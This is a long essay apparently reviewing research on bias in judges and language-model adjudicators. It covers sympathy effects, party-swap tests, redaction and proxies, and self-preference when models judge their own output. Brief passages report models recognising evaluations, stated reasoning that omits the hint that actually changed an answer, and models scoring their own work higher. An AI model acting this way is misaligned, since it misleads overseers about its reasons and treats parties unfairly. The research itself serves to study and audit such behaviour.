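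The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o to process along with the other materials. The judgment alone averaged about 229,000 tokens, well over the limit of 128,000. Posner and Saran therefore had GPT-4o summarize both documents first, whereas the judges had worked from the full versions.

The results were less uniform when Posner and Saran gave complete documents to four newer models, each at two temperatures. Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect at both temperatures and GPT-4.1 at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a reversed effect at one temperature and none at the other, and Gemini 3 Pro showed none at either. Posner and Saran suggest that summarizing had removed the subtle details that made Horvat likable. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the materials, in which those details appear only in the briefs and the agreed facts, both of which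 GPT-4o received word for word. Running one model on both the summaries and the complete documents would show whether the format matters.

Even the models that favored Horvat differed from the judges. Their sympathy effect came largely from versions in which the precedent supported reversal, and in those versions the judges had treated the two men almost alike.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

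Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, registered their design in advance and used a more ordinary dispute than a war-crimes appeal, which few judges ever hear. In their case, Gary Rodgers crashed a car and severely injured his passenger, Beatrice Parker. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied.

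The experiment varied three features:

- **The court.** A judge in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment treated as the state where both people lived.
- **The location.** The accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so switching the states reversed the legally correct answer.
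- **The people.** Details of their lives made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic. One might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, for example.

The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 of Posner and Saran's runs.

Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a sympathy effect, but the evidence about the judges is much weaker. The judges applied the cap in 33% of cases when Rodgers, who would benefit from it, was the sympathetic party, and in 29% when Parker was. With only about 30 judges in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from 28 points in the sympathetic party's favor to 19 points against.

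The judges did seem to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%.

| Court | Did the law require the cap? | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming | No | 1 of 8 |
| South Dakota | Yes | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | No | 9 of 25 |

Klerman and Spamann reported some bias toward plaintiffs in both courts in their summary of the experiment, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, which Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems. They were less sure that a firm rule restrains judges more than a flexible standard does. Their 2021 working paper had claimed "stronger evidence" for this, but the published abstract calls the evidence weak at best.

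Judges may have avoided the cap because they thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and both Wyoming judges who wrongly refused to apply the cap invoked a public policy exception. In South Dakota, however, many judges made a mistake about residence. Rodgers had moved after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. Of the 17 judges there who wrongly refused the cap, nine relied on where the two people lived after the move, and none mentioned the cap in their reasons. Five of the nine judges who wrongly *applied* the cap made the same mistake, which suggests that the errors came more from confusion than from a sense of injustice.

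The seven other models Posner and Saran tried also showed no sympathy effect. The table compares their accuracy with the results of the war-crimes appeal.

| Decider | Legally correct in the car accident | Sympathy effect in the war-crimes appeal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Reversed at one temperature |
| GPT-4o | 90% | None |
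| o4-mini | 79% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Not tested |
| Federal judges | 52% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | At one temperature |

Horvat's character swayed two models in the same direction as the judges, and those two were also the least accurate on the car accident. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but irrelevant facts might plausibly have more influence on a model that applies the law less reliably. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had.

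### Whether following the law makes a better judge

*Formalism* means deciding by the stated legal rule alone, even when the result seems unjust. A formalist would say GPT-5 judged the car accident better than the judges did. *Legal realists* think judges also respond to morality, policy and the circumstances of the case. Many realists approve of this because no rule anticipates every situation.

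Formalists can point to a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which *Judge AI* discusses. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also weighed the seriousness of the crime. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm predicting flight risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Posner and Saran object that few areas of law reduce to one measurable quantity.

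Their main argument against formalism is that if GPT-4o is a better judge because it follows precedent and ignores sympathy, then law students are also better judges than federal judges are. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* I wouldn't, but mainly because students have never run a trial or watched a witness lie, and the experiment tested neither skill. Students can be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's rudeness.

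The argument from justice is a better defense of ignoring the damages cap than of favoring Horvat. A judge who thinks caps are unjust has the same reason to disregard them for every injured plaintiff, likable or not. If all judges reasoned this way, they would depart from the rule but still treat like cases alike. The kind of sympathy shown to Horvat helps only defendants who make a good impression. In practice, the judges' dislike of the cap didn't produce equal treatment either, because some applied it and others didn't. Parker would receive $250,000 from one judge and $750,000 from another.

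Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' departures in South Dakota were errors. The standard there is open-ended, and they think a judge could reasonably choose the place of the accident. On that view, only the Wyoming cases have a clear answer. Judges got 10 of those 13 right, or 77%, so the gap with GPT-5 is smaller and the comparison rests on very few people.

The realist's other reply is that remorse might be relevant. A judge could take Horvat's regret as a sign that he never meant to assist in war crimes. In the notation used earlier, his remorse would then belong in x, with the merits, and not in a. But if judges had reasoned this way, remorse should have mattered most when the precedent required proof that he had aimed his support at the crimes. The gap between the two men was only about 5 points in that version, and 60 points when the precedent didn't require such proof.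 The groups were small, so this is only suggestive, but none of the judges mentioned this inference in their reasons.

Other experiments avoid the problem by choosing a legal question to which the party's character is irrelevant. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) asked judges whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. According to a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, judges were more likely to strike down the policy when the challenger was a female student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. The judges knew the ruling would cover all inmates, so who brought the case should have made no difference.

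In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that such experiments show judges' likes and dislikes swaying rulings that should depend on law alone. But Maroney objects that the experiments reveal little about judicial emotion more broadly, and that setting emotion against reason is a false choice. That position is compatible with the realist's view of the cap, but it doesn't justify the strip-search rulings.

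### Models that follow law or justice

If realists are right that good judging balances rules against justice, it matters whether models can strike that balance. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments that tested this with short written cases and about 50,000 decisions. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

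Unlike the people, the models did not balance law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but hardly affected the models. Prompts about sympathy made the models somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than the people.

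This supports the realists' description of how people and models differ. It doesn't establish that the people decided better, because the cases had no demonstrably correct answer. It also counts against one explanation in *Judge AI*, that respect for formal law is part of GPT's "bones", because Katz and Zamir got models, including GPT-4o, to abandon the rules by telling them to decide by justice. The war-crimes appeal was a poor case for eliciting that behavior, since many people would think justice requires convicting a general who supported atrocities, even if he is now sorry.

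The wording of an operator's instructions therefore matters a lot. If the shop tells its model to apply the refund rule, a buyer who was in the hospital on day 14 will probably lose. If it tells the model to be fair, the model may stop enforcing the deadline for everybody. Whoever writes the prompt chooses one philosophy for every buyer, whereas in a court, judges with different philosophies would disagree about the hospital case and somebody could appeal.

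All three of those models are now old. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested newer ones on real criminal cases. They collected 256 cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them for scoring. For each case, lawyers wrote up three judgments: the one the court actually gave, one that applied the statute rigidly whatever the circumstances, and one that argued from unsupported grounds. A model's decision counts toward whichever judgment has the closest outcome and sentence. The direction of its misses is then

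(rigid misses − unsupported misses) / all misses

A score of +1 means that every miss was too rigid, and −1 that every miss rested on unsupported grounds.

GPT-5.6 came closest to the real judgment in 120 of the 128 cases. Seven of its eight misses were rigid, for a score of +0.75. The other three commercial models also had more rigid misses than misses on unsupported grounds, though for Gemini 3.8 Flash the split was only seven to five. Three open-weight models showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, missed 58 cases, 39 of them on unsupported grounds.

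The best models usually reached the court's result and not the statute's default, but this does not clearly weaken the realist's complaint. The benchmark treats the court's decision as the right balance, and formalists and realists disagree about whether judges strike the right balance. Models also received comparable precedents with each case, which may have shown them how courts usually treat such circumstances. And models ranked almost the same on closeness to the court's judgments as on accuracy in naming the charge (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the benchmark may largely be measuring legal competence.

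*JusticeAxis* provides no evidence about whether sympathy affects a model's judgments, because it never presents the same crime with a more or less likable defendant. A model could favor remorseful defendants in every close case and still score well.

### From judges to models

The factorial design works better on models than on judges because a tester can give all four or eight versions to the same model, which rules out differences between groups of people. A new risk is that when a tester makes the plaintiff a drug dealer, the model may fill in other details that nobody wrote, such as how careful she is likely to have been. Posner and Saran checked for this by telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and should treat the varied features as given. GPT-5 still followed the law every time.

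GPT-5's perfect score is also hard to interpret, because an effect can go undetected when the case is easy for the model. Suppose the correct answer leads the wrong one by 7 in the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and making the party who should win unlikable reduces that lead by 1. At temperature 1, the chance of a correct answer falls from 99.91% to 99.75%, a difference almost certainly too small to detect in 200 runs. In an evenly balanced case, the same reduction would lower that party's chance of winning from 50% to 27%.

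Sympathy effects can also appear in one case and not in another. Llama 4 Scout and the federal judges as a group both favored Horvat but showed no sympathy effect in the car accident case. Testing either on the car accident alone would have made them look impartial.

The design can also mislead testers about which traits affect a model's decisions. Horvat and Vuković differ in remorse, nationality and attitude to the tribunal. If a model favored remorse but also favored Serbs, the two effects could cancel out, and the tester would record no effect.

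The refund shop would therefore have to vary the buyer's manner, name and history separately, and include claims that its adjudicator approves about half the time. If it finds no effect, it should publish the largest effect that its test could have missed. For manner, that might be two percentage points for claims about a cracked screen and twenty for claims about a scuffed lid.

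## Tests that swap a party's identity

The sympathy experiments changed several facts about a person at once. A *party swap* can change just one, such as a party's race, gender, religion or wealth. The tester submits the case with and without the change. If the decisions differ more often than they do for two identical files, that fact influenced them.

### Race and 133 trial judges

Law professors Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have spent years testing judges at training conferences. *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, a 2009 article by Guthrie, Rachlinski and colleagues, reports on 133 judges from three jurisdictions that asked to remain anonymous.

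The judges took an implicit association test, which times how fast people pair Black and white faces with good and bad words. Of the 85 white judges, 87% were faster when white faces were paired with good words. On average, the white judges were faster with this pairing by 216 milliseconds, compared with 158 for white people who had taken a similar test online. Black judges were faster with it by an average of only 26 milliseconds, too small a difference to show a clear preference.

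The judges also decided three invented cases. Two, about a shoplifter and an armed robber, didn't give the defendant's race, but a computer task had subliminally primed some of the judges to think of Black people. The priming made no clear difference on average, but primed judges with a white preference tended to be harsher, and those with the opposite preference tended to be more lenient. The third case, about a battery charge, stated the defendant's race, and the white judges treated Black and white defendants much alike. Guthrie and colleagues concluded that unconscious bias can influence judges' decisions, but that judges can compensate for it if they are motivated enough.

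These experiments don't show how often race changes real rulings. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of research on judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) wrote that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases are skewed by prejudice or politics. They added that researchers look mainly for failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than they are.

### Why a model can see both versions

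As in the sympathy experiments, each judge can see only one version, so researchers have to compare groups. With 133 judges split about evenly into two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 percentage points in a close case, and will usually miss a smaller one. They also can't tell whether the swap would have changed any particular judge's decision.

A model can decide both versions of a case file, because it starts the second with no memory of the first. Running each version a thousand times would be enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points in outcome rates for that file.

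### JudiFair

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents JudiFair, the most detailed party swap in a legal setting, built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts chose 65 *labels*, kinds of fact that shouldn't affect a sentence. Some describe traits of the defendant or victim, such as gender, ethnicity, religion and wealth. Others describe the judge, prosecutor or defense lawyer, or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online.

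Each label has two or more values, 161 in all. For wealth, the defendant has no savings in one version of the file and a million yuan in another. Combining 161 values with 1,100 judgments gives 177,100 versions. Hu and colleagues left out crimes for which a label is legally relevant, such as bribery when the label was the defendant's occupation. They told 16 models to act as a judge and return a sentence in months, and ran 15 of them at temperature 0.

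*Inconsistency* is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when a label's value changes, averaged over the labels. At temperature 0 it ranged from 7.5% to 58.8%, with a median of 17%. These figures don't subtract the noise floor, so they overstate the effect of the labels by an unknown amount. Raising the temperature to 1 increased inconsistency for the model Phi 4 from 17% to 77% with the same labels, so most of that increase must be noise.

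To measure bias, Hu and colleagues used a regression that gives every judgment its own baseline:

ln(months + 1) = baseline of the judgment + α × (label value) + error

A value of α means a percentage change of e^α − 1. The table shows how some of the larger published effects would change a five-year sentence.

| Model | Change in the file | Effect on the sentence | Months added to or taken off five years |
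|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | Defendant is a woman, not a man | −3% | −2 |
| GLM 4 | Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5% | −3 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Defendant is a woman, not a man | +11% | +7 |
| Mistral NeMo | Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | −13% | −8 |
| LFM 7B | *Judge* has no savings, not a million yuan | −40% | −24 |

Hu and colleagues also publish effects in months, which measure how far a label moves the model's sentence toward or away from the real court's. For women sentenced by Gemini Flash 1.5, the figure is 7.4 months. This can't be read as 7.4 extra months in prison, because a sentence can get closer to the real one by getting longer or shorter.

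The direction of the gender effect is less clear than Hu and colleagues suggest. They write that models generally treated women more leniently where gender mattered, as real courts do. But of the nine models their tables list with a significant gender effect, six gave women *longer* sentences. The same six gave ethnic minorities shorter sentences than Han Chinese defendants. This pattern doesn't look like a simple copy of the prejudices in court records, and it would be worth checking how the inserted text fitted the case files.

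### How many of the effects are real

Hu and colleagues set the significance threshold at 10%, twice the usual 5%. Each of the 65 labels has one reference value, which leaves 96 other values to compare with their label's reference. By chance alone, about 9.6 of these comparisons per model should appear significant, or about 144 false alarms across the 15 models.

They dealt with this by asking whether a model has more flagged values than chance would produce. If τ is the threshold and N the number of comparisons, the probability of k or more false alarms is

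P(k or more) = Σ from l = k to N of C(N, l) × τ^l × (1 − τ)^(N − l)

where C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons out of N. With 96 comparisons and a threshold of 0.1, twelve or more flags occur by chance about 25% of the time. That was the result for LFM 40B, which therefore has no demonstrated bias. The other 14 models had between 19 and 39 flags, and chance would almost never produce so many. A stricter threshold of 0.05 led to the same conclusion.

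The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they all use the same judgments, so one odd group of files could trigger several flags together. This dependence makes the probabilities too small, but it is hard to believe that it turned ten flags into 39.

The test shows that a model responds to *some* of the labels, but not which ones. GLM 4 had 27 flags, about ten of which could be false. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here means accepting an effect only if its probability under chance is below about 0.0005. All five effects in the table meet this threshold, but many smaller ones don't, such as a 1% longer sentence from GLM 4 for a defendant registered in another province.

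Models with more accurate sentences also had more labels flagged as biased, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Statistical power could explain part of this, because an effect of the same size is easier to detect in a less noisy model. This may also be why Hu and colleagues found fewer biased labels at temperature 1, and they acknowledge that randomness may mask bias.

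None of the 16 models is recent, and most are small. The sentences they gave differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, so no court would have used these models. JudiFair is more useful as a guide to running a party swap than as evidence of how a model released in late 2026 would behave.

### Newer models

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The invented cases covered ten kinds of decision, including sentencing, insurance claims and content removal. In one case, police arrest a first-time offender with two grams of marijuana, and the tester changes the offender's name from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions.

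Changing a party's name or race flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Basu and Chakraborty compared this with changing only punctuation or a synonym, which flipped about 5%. By that standard, they found no demographic effect in any of the ten areas. But each model was tested on only about 100 demographic pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had no flips, but its true rate could still be nearly 4%.

Other changes had larger effects. Crediting a claim to a less prestigious source flipped 5.8% of decisions, and rewording the same statistic ("95% survived" or "5% died") flipped 5.0%. In investment advice, the change in prestige flipped 22.6%. An investor might reasonably trust a bank's top analyst more than an anonymous blog, so a source's credentials could count as part of the merits, as Tariq's past claims might. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless call the prestige effect bias. The effect of rewording is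 harder to defend, because the statistic stayed the same.

Results also vary between tasks. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 test in which 18 models reviewed the work of contact-center staff and between 5.4% and 13% of verdicts flipped.

### An average of zero

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, while a measure of bias counts only the imbalance between them. Suppose the refund shop runs 100 different files, once with Anna's name and once with Tariq's:

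| | Tariq refunded | Tariq refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna refunded** | 60 files | 10 files |
| **Anna refused** | 10 files | 20 files |

Each name gets 70 refunds, so the average effect is zero, but 20 files had a different result under the other name. If two runs of an unchanged file disagree 4% of the time, noise explains only about four of the 20, and the name probably changed the other 16. A refund gained by one buyer doesn't make up for a refund lost by another buyer with the same name. To find out which results the name changed, the shop has to run each file many times under both names.

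*Judicial Decision making and Bias* describes an experiment on white doctors with an unconscious preference for white people. Given identical symptoms, they diagnosed heart disease more often in Black patients than in white ones, but were less likely to treat the Black patients they had diagnosed. The two disparities canceled out, so equal numbers of Black and white patients got the treatment, and an auditor who counted only treatments would have missed both disparities.

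### What a name stands for

A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race. If a model treats Jamal Washington worse than James Smith, it may be reacting to a guess about his income. JudiFair gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The defendant's wealth on its own had a listed effect in nine models, and eight of them gave the penniless defendant a shorter sentence. A name that suggested both poverty and minority status could therefore have two effects that cancel each other out.

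Testers can separate these signals by changing one at a time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritize emergency patients, uses several kinds of swap. One changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another changes Keisha to Aaliyah, which measures how much a change of name matters when race and gender stay the same. JudiFair states the trait outright instead of using names, but such statements seldom appear in real files.

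For the shop, the objection affects the explanation more than the verdict. Its refund rule doesn't mention race or income, so a refusal caused by Tariq's name breaks the rule whichever of the two the name signalled. The objection matters a lot to a lawyer who has to prove *racial* discrimination, and to an engineer who has to fix the actual cause.

### Whether race can be swapped at all

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the reasoning behind the test. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) takes its title from a comedy sketch in which Murphy disguises himself as a white man and finds that everybody treats him better. A party swap likewise assumes that a tester can change a person's race while keeping everything else about the person the same.

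Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, made up partly of the neighborhoods, schools and police treatment that go with it. On this view, a tester who holds all of these fixed while changing a party's race has removed most of what race is, and is comparing little more than two signals. The experiment also can't determine which differences in treatment are wrong, because that requires an account of what the category means in a society and what its members are owed.

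In JudiFair, some inserted sentences contradicted the rest of the file, and Hu and colleagues told the models to believe the inserted sentence. The edited file may then describe a person who could hardly exist, and a model's reaction to such a file is weak evidence of how it would treat real defendants.

I think the objection weakens a passing result more than a failing one. If the shop's system refuses Tariq and refunds Anna on the same file, we don't need a theory of race to see that the name had an influence it shouldn't have had. But a system that ignores the name may still refuse him because of the three parcels that his district's courier broke. A system can therefore pass a party swap, which tests only whether it reacts to the label, and still treat the people who bear that label unfairly.

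### Short prompts and real files

Most party-swap tests use a few invented sentences, while real files are long, messy and full of social detail. To check whether this matters, Basu and Chakraborty wrote 200 demographic pairs from real criminal records in Florida. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of them, compared with 2% of its invented pairs across all ten areas. This suggests that invented cases may understate the effect of identity, but does not prove it. The 95% interval for the real records runs from 4.6% to 12%, which includes the 5% that trivial edits produced. Real cases may also be closer calls, and therefore noisier, and nobody measured how trivial edits affect them.

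Evidence from hiring is clearer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias worked well with simple prompts. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so a tester who looked only for bias against Black candidates or women would have missed the effect. An operator can make its tests realistic by using its own past files and changing one fact in each.

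Realistic files also reduce the risk that a model will recognize a test and behave better than usual. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its decisions as a result.

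People can sometimes correct for bias when they are motivated to. Guthrie and colleagues discuss a video-game experiment in which most white adults were quicker to shoot Black targets, but those who were strongly motivated to control their prejudice avoided this error. If a model reacts similarly, an explicit prompt such as "the buyer is Black" will make it look fairer than it is. Testers can use subtler cues, such as a name in a signature, and mix the altered files with ordinary ones.

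### Redaction and proxies

*Redaction* means removing facts about the parties before the decider sees the case. It is an obvious remedy when a model fails a party swap, because the model can't react to the word "Tariq" if the word isn't there. Schools have long used a version of it when they mark exams without names.

Even swapping the words that state a party's identity is harder than it sounds. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that swaps gender and race words. The program has to work out whether "her" corresponds to "him" or "his", and leave "White House" and "white wine" unchanged. It doesn't change names or indirect clues, and a redaction program built on the same word list would also leave them in the file.

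A *proxy* is a feature left in the case, such as dialect or address, that reveals a removed fact about a party. Proxies can reveal more together than separately. Suppose one buyer in ten belongs to Tariq's ethnic group, and members of the group are six times as likely as other buyers to live in his district and five times as likely to speak his dialect. Even with no names in the file, a model could estimate the chance that he belongs to the group at 40% from the district alone, or 36% from the dialect alone. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the chance to 77%.

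*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) tested seven models on neighborhoods in cities including Chicago and Los Angeles, and found that a neighborhood's name changed every model's judgment of its safety. These judgments correlated with the share of Black residents. After adjusting for crime and income, the paper found a clear separate effect of that share only in GPT-4o. The other models' judgments may have reflected crime, which is closely correlated with race in those cities. It makes little difference to an honest buyer with a cracked laptop whether a model rates his neighborhood as unsafe because of its residents' race or its homicide rate.

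The shop can't remove every proxy, because some of them are evidence. It needs the delivery address to check that the parcel arrived, and Tariq's own description of the damage is written in his dialect. Instead, a model can fill in a short form (was the screen cracked, on what date did the buyer complain), and ordinary software can apply the rule to the form. Basu and Chakraborty tried this on nine models, counting flips from names, prestige and wording together. The flip rate fell for seven, including Kimi-K2.5, where it went from 5.5% to zero. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model filled in the form inconsistently. The model still reads the whole file, so it can still affect the decision through how it fills in the form.

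Redaction also makes the name-swap test useless, because Anna's and Tariq's files are identical once the names are gone and the system passes automatically. The auditor has to swap the proxies instead, by changing the district or rewriting the message in another dialect. To compare real results between groups, the shop must also keep the removed facts where the adjudicator can't read them.

### Whether written reasons reveal the influence

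Reading judges' stated reasons can't replace swap tests, though it would take much less work than running thousands of swaps. The judges who went easier on the likable war-crimes defendant never mentioned his character. Judges write for appeals courts and know which reasons are acceptable. Models have learned from an enormous number of such texts, so their stated reasons may have the same problem.

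In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed the real cause in most cases. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, the models' reasoning also gave no sign of the race and gender preferences in their decisions.

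Basu and Chakraborty's 2026 data suggest why reading the reasons is so unhelpful. They collected 140 flips of all kinds and used a separate program to compare the two explanations in each pair. In 80% of the pairs, the explanation changed in substance along with the decision. The figure was 87% for flips caused by noise or by a change of name or race, though there were only about two dozen of these. They call flips with different explanations "reasoned", but when only a name has changed, a new explanation is no evidence that the merits called for a new result. The refund to Anna and the refusal to Tariq might both look sound if read separately.

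*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats fairness as a separate requirement, noting that bias can make a model unfit for use even when its result and reasoning both appear correct.

Reasons are still worth keeping because they can mention a fact that influenced the decision, even though a fact's absence from them isn't informative. If the system writes that Tariq "has a pattern of returns", the shop learns that his history may be affecting decisions and can test that next.

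## Deciders with a stake in the outcome

So far Anna and Tariq have differed only in facts about themselves. A decider may also favor a party because of a tie between the two of them. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties must withdraw. A language model owns no shares, but several kinds of tie could work like a stake:

- The model judges its own output, as when the shop sends Tariq's appeal to the model that refused him.
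- It judges the output of another model in its *family*, the group of models that one developer builds along the same lines.
- Its developer is a party. A customer might want a refund for a chatbot subscription from the company that made the adjudicator.
- One party's submission is AI-written. Anna may have had a chatbot write her complaint, while Tariq typed his own.

The model gains no money in any of these cases, so an operator can't use the legal rule about financial interests to decide when to replace the model. That depends on whether the tie changes its decisions, and by how much.

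### Measuring self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. It is hard to measure because a model that picks its own answers 70% of the time may actually write the better answer that often.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference against a neutral standard, the majority verdict of three models from other developers. Qwen2.5-72B underrated itself, giving its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B when the panel gave them 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested mild self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated itself by 41.7 points, and a mid-sized one by only 2.1. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human raters on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

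Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answer more often.

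A figure like 86% may partly reflect confusion. A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at telling which solution is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the better answer the same, and measured

self-preference = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

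On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%. It also voted for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so only 23 percentage points were self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attributed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to this kind of uncertainty about the right answer. Many small models showed no remaining self-preference, while some of the largest still showed around 20 points on particular tasks.

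If the model repeats its mistake, Tariq loses his appeal whether the cause is self-preference or confusion, but the remedy depends on the cause. Without any self-preference, Llama 3.3 70B would still have backed the wrong answer 42% of the time. A confused decider needs to be replaced with a more capable one, and a replacement that merely has no tie to the first decision may be no better.

### Judging selections instead of prose

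Those experiments used text, and a model's text carries its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether:

1. They started with a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which made 300 selections. Nobody wrote a story.
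2. They checked that models still differed in what they picked. A simple classifier named the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.
3. Every model scored all 300 selections three times, from 1 to 7 on four qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them.
4. A regression then estimated how much higher a model scored its own selections, after allowing for how severe each model was and how good each model's selections were.

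Before that adjustment, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points. But nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the adjustment, the self-preference effect was 0.18 points across all ten models, and 0.003 points without two models that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores.

Because dropping two of the ten models may look selective, Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary by model. The average effect was again not significant, but the effect varied a lot between models, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some models may favor themselves while others mark themselves down, which would not show in the average.

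The second experiment added labels. For each model, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one from another model, that it had scored almost equally before. The model then scored each selection again under both labels, so that half the labels were false. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
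|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten models scored selections higher when they were labeled "your own selection" than when they were labeled "another language model". Six raised scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "another language model", and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "your own selection".

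Labels also affected the models' scores for research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. Neither experiment involved an appeal, but a shop would be wise not to tell a model reviewing a refused claim that the model made the original decision.

Company names have a less consistent effect. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four human-written documents under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude". On average, the scores each model gave under its own family name differed from those it gave under rival names by no more than 0.1 points out of 10. Gemini's were higher and the other two models' were lower. Some single documents showed much larger effects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under the Claude name than under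 a rival's, and a book extract 0.56 points lower.

### Style and family

Self-preference also appears when the models judge prose. In a second experiment, Popov had the same three model families write 90 texts and removed the writers' names. After adjusting for each writer's quality and each judge's severity, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points too high and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points too high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points too low. Style probably explains part of this. When *Beyond the Surface* had another model rewrite both answers in one style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

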